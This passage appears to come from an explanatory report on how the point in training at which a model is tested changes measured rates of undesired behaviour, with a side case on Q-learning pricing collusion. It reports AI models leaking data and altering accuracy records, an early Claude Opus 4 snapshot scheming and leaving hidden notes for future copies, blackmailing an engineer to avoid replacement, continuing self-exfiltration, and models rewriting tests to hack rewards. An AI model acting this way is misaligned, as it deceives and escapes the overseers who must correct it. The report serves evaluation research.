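Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Half*, looked for similar behaviour in a wider range of models. They trained eight models, most with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, on ordinary programming problems with extra information in the system prompt. For example, a prompt might say that a file recorded the model's accuracy and that developers might abandon the model if it did badly. They checked whether the model's code did anything harmful, such as changing the recorded accuracy, deleting another model or sending out confidential data.

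Of the 108 prompts, a third told the model to do something harmful, a third hinted at it, and a third gave only background information. With background information alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did something harmful in 74.4% of training runs. The other seven models did so in 3.3% to 29.2% of runs.

These figures are shares of runs that contained at least one harmful act, so they are a poor measure of how often the model misbehaved within a run. If every run had 1,000 rollouts and the same constant rate of harmful acts, a rate of only 0.14% per rollout would produce the 74.4% figure. This measure is appropriate when a single act could cause serious damage, but it does not show whether the behaviour was becoming more or less common.

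Zhang and colleagues measured the share of harmful rollouts over time in one scenario, in which the prompt told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to leak data. When the reward depended only on solving the programming problem, the share fell quickly and levelled off at a low but nonzero value. The model tended to write harmful code in place of a solution, so those rollouts earned little reward. When the researchers also rewarded the model for following instructions, the share rose instead. A metric that records only whether a run contained at least one harmful act would score both runs the same, though their rates moved in opposite directions. With a more capable model, the share might not fall even in the first run, because the model could add the harmful code to a working solution and earn the full reward.

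The rate of harm also depended on how a model received the information. In another test, two small reasoning models worked as agents and found the background information in a file next to the programming problem. One did something harmful in 84.2% of runs and the other in 69.2%, compared with 3.3% and 5.8% when the information was in the system prompt. The file's name, which marked it as an important message, may have contributed to the increase.

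The scenarios were designed to provoke harmful behaviour, so these percentages do not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be sporadic in current practice because it usually depends on particular background information or a particular environment. They note that some sandboxes allow network access by default and that some open-source training code uses no sandbox, so even a rare harmful act could have real effects.

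## How the length of training changes the verdict

A developer may argue that a finished system is safe because an undesired behaviour was frequent early in training and rare later. This argument depends on four premises. The first is that the behaviour really became rarer, since a detector that misses more and more cases can produce the same curve. The second is that the rate has settled, since a rate that looks flat can still be changing slowly. The third is that the developer releases the same system that the testers measured, and the fourth is that people use it under the conditions of the test.

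Whether the rate of undesired behaviour has converged matters less if training stops at the tested checkpoint, because a frozen checkpoint has a definite rate under given conditions, whether or not more training would change it. If training continues after the test, or the system keeps learning in use, the rate needs to have settled for the test result to keep applying.

### The tested snapshot and the released model

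Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave an early snapshot of it to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals against the wishes of developers or users. Anthropic published the findings in its system card, the safety report released with the model. The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other advanced model that Apollo had studied. In some tests it forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

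Anthropic attributed most of this to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Most of Apollo's scenarios used system prompts that instructed the model to pursue a goal whatever the consequences. Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Restoring it did not fully solve the problem, so Anthropic had to change its training in several other ways. In one test, the system prompt instructed the model to help sell sham medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

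The snapshot's high rate may therefore not have been transient, in that more of the same training might have left it unchanged. Anthropic changed the training, so nobody knows what the original recipe would have produced if run for longer.

When it published the system card, Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It inferred from similar scenarios that the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models. Apollo later ran its tests on the released version and described the results in Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*:

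| Instructions to the model | Tasks with less scheming | Tasks with more scheming | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal, and nothing else matters | 4 | 3 | no significant change |
| A goal without that pressure, or no goal | 5 | 1 | about half |

Even the halved rate was higher than that of any Claude Sonnet model in the comparison, so Anthropic's inference was too optimistic, at least relative to its own models. Apollo was still unsure whether its advice had been too cautious. It suggested it should have recommended finding the cause of the scheming and doing more safety training before deployment. That wording would have suited an unfinished model better, because it leaves open how a later version will behave.

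Outside testers still do not always receive the released version. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists its early 2026 tests of "near-final" checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. A near-final checkpoint is probably a good guide to the released model, but a small difference between two policies does not guarantee similar behaviour. If an update has at most a 0.1% chance of changing each token, it could still change up to 63% of 1,000-token answers, since $1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$. Repeating the test on the released model avoids this uncertainty.

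A released system also contains more than the model. On malicious coding requests, Claude Opus 4 had a safety score of 88% on its own and close to 100% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. Testers should state whether they measured the model alone or with the safeguards.

### The test and ordinary use

Even the right checkpoint can have a different rate in use. If condition c makes up a share $w_c$ of all uses, and the model's rate of undesired behaviour under that condition is $u_c$, the overall rate is

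$$u_{\text{use}}=\sum_c w_c\,u_c$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of ordinary conversations and in 40% of those where the system prompt instructs it to succeed by any means. If one conversation in 1,000 has such a prompt, the overall rate is 0.14%. If one in 20 does, the overall rate is 2.1%. A developer can measure the rate for each kind of conversation, $u_c$, before release, but the share of conversations of that kind, $w_c$, depends on the users and can change while the model stays the same.

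A high rate of undesired behaviour in a constructed scenario may be a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that a new model would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The system prompt told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. It blackmailed the engineer in 84% of rollouts, even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

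A low rate can also mislead. Claude Opus 4 rarely started an attempt to copy itself to an outside server, but if the prompt led it to believe it had already escaped, it generally carried on. Ordinary training had not substantially penalised this, and Anthropic added targeted countermeasures only very late, so the behaviour was still largely present at release. A test that covered only the start of an escape would have missed this behaviour.

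### Testing at the wrong time

A *false alarm* occurs when testers measure a behaviour before it declines and attribute the early rate to the finished system. Testing OLMo-3-7B-Think at step 200 would have produced a false alarm. *False reassurance* is the opposite error, in which testers measure before a behaviour appears or while it is temporarily rare. The models that rewrote their tests would have seemed honest if tested at around step 20.

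Developers can also underestimate the rate of undesired behaviour by choosing the checkpoint that looks best. Suppose 16 checkpoints all have a true rate of 10%, and a tester measures each on a different set of 100 items. The lowest of the 16 readings will be about 5% on average, so a developer who releases that checkpoint and reports its reading will report about half the true rate. Using one set of items to choose the checkpoint and another to measure it again avoids this error.

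Selecting a checkpoint is useful when the checkpoints' rates of undesired behaviour really differ, but it can still pick a temporary state, such as the low point of an oscillation. That does no harm if the developer releases the checkpoint unchanged, but resuming training may bring the higher rate back.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

The verdict on a pricing algorithm can depend heavily on the length of training. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers, each controlled by its own Q-learning program. In each period, both programs saw the two prices from the period before and chose one of 15 prices, with profit as the reward. The undesired behaviour was *collusion*, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level by punishing anyone who undercuts. The programs could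 not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude.

The programs explored with epsilon-greedy choices, and the chance of a random price faded as

$$\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}$$

The researchers tried 100 values of β and 100 step sizes. They counted a run as converged when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all runs converged. In the middle of the range, with β = 0.00001, convergence took 850,000 periods on average.

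To compare profits, they calculated the *profit gain*

$$\Delta=\frac{\pi-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N}$$

where π is the average profit per seller, $\pi_N$ the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi_M$ the profit if the sellers acted as a monopoly. After convergence, the profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the settings.

High profits alone do not prove collusion, since programs that learned badly might also charge too much. The researchers therefore forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price in response, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that cut first lost money overall. When the programs placed little value on future profit, so that punishment was no longer a deterrent, the profit gain dropped to as little as 16%. Most of that remaining gain could come from rounding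 to the 15 available prices.

The profit gain was also fairly high at the very beginning, but for a different reason. The programs were choosing at random from prices that were, on average, above the competitive level. As they explored less, this part of the gain faded and learned collusion gradually replaced it. A tester who measured the gain early could therefore report collusion that did not yet exist, or dismiss high prices as a side effect of exploration just before collusion emerged.

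Some critics doubt that the final prices reflect sophisticated strategies. Abada and Lambin (2020) simulated programs that bought and sold stored electricity, and argued that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration. A program that has rarely tried the alternatives may never discover that a lower price would be more profitable. They also found that a regulator may be able to prevent the high prices by intervening during training. In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023), Calvano and colleagues accepted that learning programs sometimes settle on high prices even where collusion is impossible, and examined how exploration determines whether collusion is genuine. In their original experiment, the punishments are good evidence that the collusion was genuine.

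A strategy can satisfy the convergence rule by staying unchanged for 100,000 periods and still not be stable under further exploration. Q-learning updates its plans only for the situations it visits. Once exploration has nearly ended, the two programs keep meeting the same few combinations of prices, so their plans for all other situations stay fixed. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) proposes instead measuring the long-run share of time that sellers spend at high prices while they continue to explore. Demand in real markets changes, so sellers may never be able to stop exploring, and this measure would be closer to what their customers experience.

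A more practical objection is that convergence takes too long. If prices change once an hour, 850,000 periods take 97 years. After the first year, a seller with β = 0.00001 would still choose about 92% of its prices at random. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) makes a similar calculation, and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning finds collusive strategies "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". The converged rate therefore doesn't describe what customers would experience if sellers learned entirely in the market.

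Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise well before convergence and that firms can train their programs in a simulator, where a run takes seconds. But a program trained in a simulator may face different conditions in use. When the researchers turned exploration off and paired converged programs with new partners, the average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Testing a program with its training partner would therefore overstate how much it colludes when it first meets a new partner, and a short test with a new partner would understate how much it colludes later.

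These simulations don't show that firms' pricing programs collude in this way today. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, found little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices. The simulations are more useful as a warning against judging an algorithm by a single point on its learning curve.

### Reward that rises while quality falls

Longer training can also make a system worse at the task itself. When a reward model stands in for human judgement, the policy may first improve and then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The learned reward keeps rising, but independent ratings of quality fall. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. The early checkpoint is then better than the late one, which is the reverse of what happens with an early spike.

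*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) looked for over-optimisation between neighbouring checkpoints of small language models, about the size of GPT-2. The study compared the checkpoints' answers to the same 64 prompts, with two commercial language models as judges rating each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. It counted a change as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while the main judge's rating fell. For example, one model's advice on tax software went from naming real products to inventing one called "UberTax". The reward rose, while one judge's rating fell from 6 to 2 and the other's from 7 to 4.

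The highest rate occurred under PPO with no penalty for drifting away from the starting model. There, 37 of 256 comparisons (14.5%) met the definition:

| | Rating rose | Rating fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned reward rose** | 26 | 37 |
| **Learned reward fell** | 30 | 27 |

In the other 136 comparisons, at least one of the two scores stayed the same. The table is only weak evidence of over-optimisation, because about 34 comparisons would have landed in the top right cell if the reward and the rating had moved independently, and 37 did. Each judge also rated each answer only once, so some of the changes are probably noise.

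Abahana found that in 3 of 12 training settings, reward hacking appeared on some individual prompts but not in the average over all prompts. The average could be hiding a real decline on a few prompts, but random changes in ratings would produce the same pattern. More ratings per answer and several seeds would help distinguish between these explanations.

The usual remedy for over-optimisation is *early stopping*, in which the developer measures quality independently of the learned reward during training and keeps the checkpoint where quality was highest. Suppose the learned reward rises from 0.5 at step 400 to 0.8 at step 800, while the average rating from human readers falls from 6.2 to 5.1. The developer would release the checkpoint from step 400. The developer could not have made this choice from the learned reward alone, because it was still rising.

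Stopping training at the first decline in ratings would often be too soon, because ratings fluctuate and some real declines reverse, as the decline in honesty did in several of the Datalog runs. Developers therefore usually continue for a while after an apparent peak and return to the earlier checkpoint if quality does not recover. They also need to measure the chosen checkpoint on new items, because selecting for high ratings tends to favour checkpoints that were rated highly partly by chance.

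Early stopping can also prevent reward hacking, but developers may get little warning. Under the GRPO formula, the trick that starts in one rollout in a million appears in only 0.04% of rollouts at step 950 and in half of them at step 1,000. A developer who saves and tests a checkpoint every 50 steps would find almost nothing at step 950 and a hacking model at step 1,000, and could release the earlier one. But the trick is already 400 times as common in that checkpoint as at the start, and further training on the same tasks could make it dominant within about 50 steps.

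Stopping training early can preserve a problem that further training would reduce, as it would have done with OLMo-3-7B-Think at step 450. If one undesired behaviour is declining while another is rising, no stopping point is best for both, and the developer has to decide which matters more.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

If developers knew roughly when hacking would begin, they could choose a safer length of training in advance. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva built *SimHack*, a simulator that estimates the onset of hacking from a few runs that use less compute. Onset again means the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. The simulator is based on 325 runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters trained on medium and hard LeetCode problems.

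Most runs contained the loophole from the test-rewriting experiment, which let a model supply its own test function. In the others, the prompt asked for minimal code and showed a few example tests. Code that passed only those examples earned full reward, so a model could hack by writing the expected outputs into its code.

The initial hacking rate does not determine onset, partly because training strengthens some shortcuts more than others. In the runs with visible examples, flawed attempts that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first, while openly copied outputs were much rarer but eventually took over. Honest success also competes with hacking. This may be why putting easy problems first made hacking worse, since correct answers became scarce once only hard problems remained.

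*SimHack* ignores the network's parameters and tracks three numbers for each problem: the share of answers that are correct, the share that hack and the share that do neither. A simulation works as follows:

1. The researchers sample many answers from the untrained policy to estimate the starting shares, using 1,024 answers per problem for the test-function loophole.
2. The simulator takes the problems that the recipe schedules for the next step and draws random outcomes according to their current shares.
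3. It gives each outcome an advantage relative to the other answers to the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. It updates the shares for every problem, including those it did not draw, and returns to the second step.

In simplified form, the update is

$$S_{t+1}\propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t)$$

$S_t$ holds all the shares at step t, $B_t$ is the batch of outcomes, and ⊙ means that the program multiplies matching entries. The term with α makes existing behaviour more or less common, much like the replicator equation. The term with β lets a hack on one problem encourage hacking on others. The simulator learns both from real runs. (The working version applies the update to log-odds and smooths it over several steps.)

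For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with one recipe. They then predicted the onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model and trained that model ten times with each. The predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of the target recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5%. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67 for the real runs. It can outperform real training because 100 simulations reduce the effect of chance more than five runs do.

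One of the eight recipes, which used a low learning rate, had an error of exactly zero under both methods. The researchers recorded the last step as the onset whenever a run never reached 50%, so probably no real or simulated run with this recipe reached it. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs. The simulator is still more accurate, but the headline figure slightly understates its error.

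The ten small runs took about 133 hours of GPU time, less than three runs of the larger model take. Once the simulator exists, testing another recipe takes almost no computation. The researchers used it to compare many orders of the same problems, then trained the larger model with four promising orders they had designed by hand. With these orders, hacking took over after 96.6% more training steps on average than with four standard orders. Before that point, the new orders also produced 4.7% more correct solutions without hacking.

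The delay protects users if training ends before hacking starts, but it can mislead anyone who compares recipes at one fixed step. In that example, a test at step 150 would show hacking dominating under one order, while another would appear safe even though it might be only 47 steps from the same outcome.

The evidence covers one kind of task and two loopholes that the researchers created. Programs could recognise the hacks reliably, and the main accuracy test used only one of the loopholes. The target recipes drew on the same pool of problems as the runs that trained the simulator. *SimHack* needs earlier runs in which someone has observed the hack, so it cannot forecast a strategy that nobody has thought to label. Its accuracy on large commercial models and long agent tasks is unknown.

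### What to report about the length of training

A published rate of undesired behaviour should come with enough detail for a reader to check whether the timing could have changed the verdict:

- the training step and version tested, whether it is the version released, and anything the developer changed in between
- how the developer chose that checkpoint, and whether the reported rate comes from items that played no part in the choice
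- the rates at earlier checkpoints, including any peak
- how long the rate has stayed within a stated tolerance, with the learning rate, exploration and reward over that period
- how many seeds the developer ran, and the result of each
- the prompts, tools, safeguards and sampling settings in the test, and how they differ from expected use
- any rare behaviour that was still becoming more common when measurement stopped

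For the invented coding model that rewrote its tests, such a report might read:

We released the checkpoint from step 800, which we had fixed as the end of training before the run began. It rewrote the tests in 3.0% of answers to 1,000 problems (95% interval 2.1–4.3%), down from 21.0% at step 200. Five seeds ended between 2.4% and 3.5%. When we extended all five runs to step 1,600 at the same constant learning rate, the rates stayed between 2.5% and 3.4%, but in one run successful rewriting grew from 1 rollout in 12,800 to 26 in 12,800 and was still increasing. We measured these rates on single programming problems with an editable test file and have not tested longer tasks. The rate would need to be measured again after any further training.
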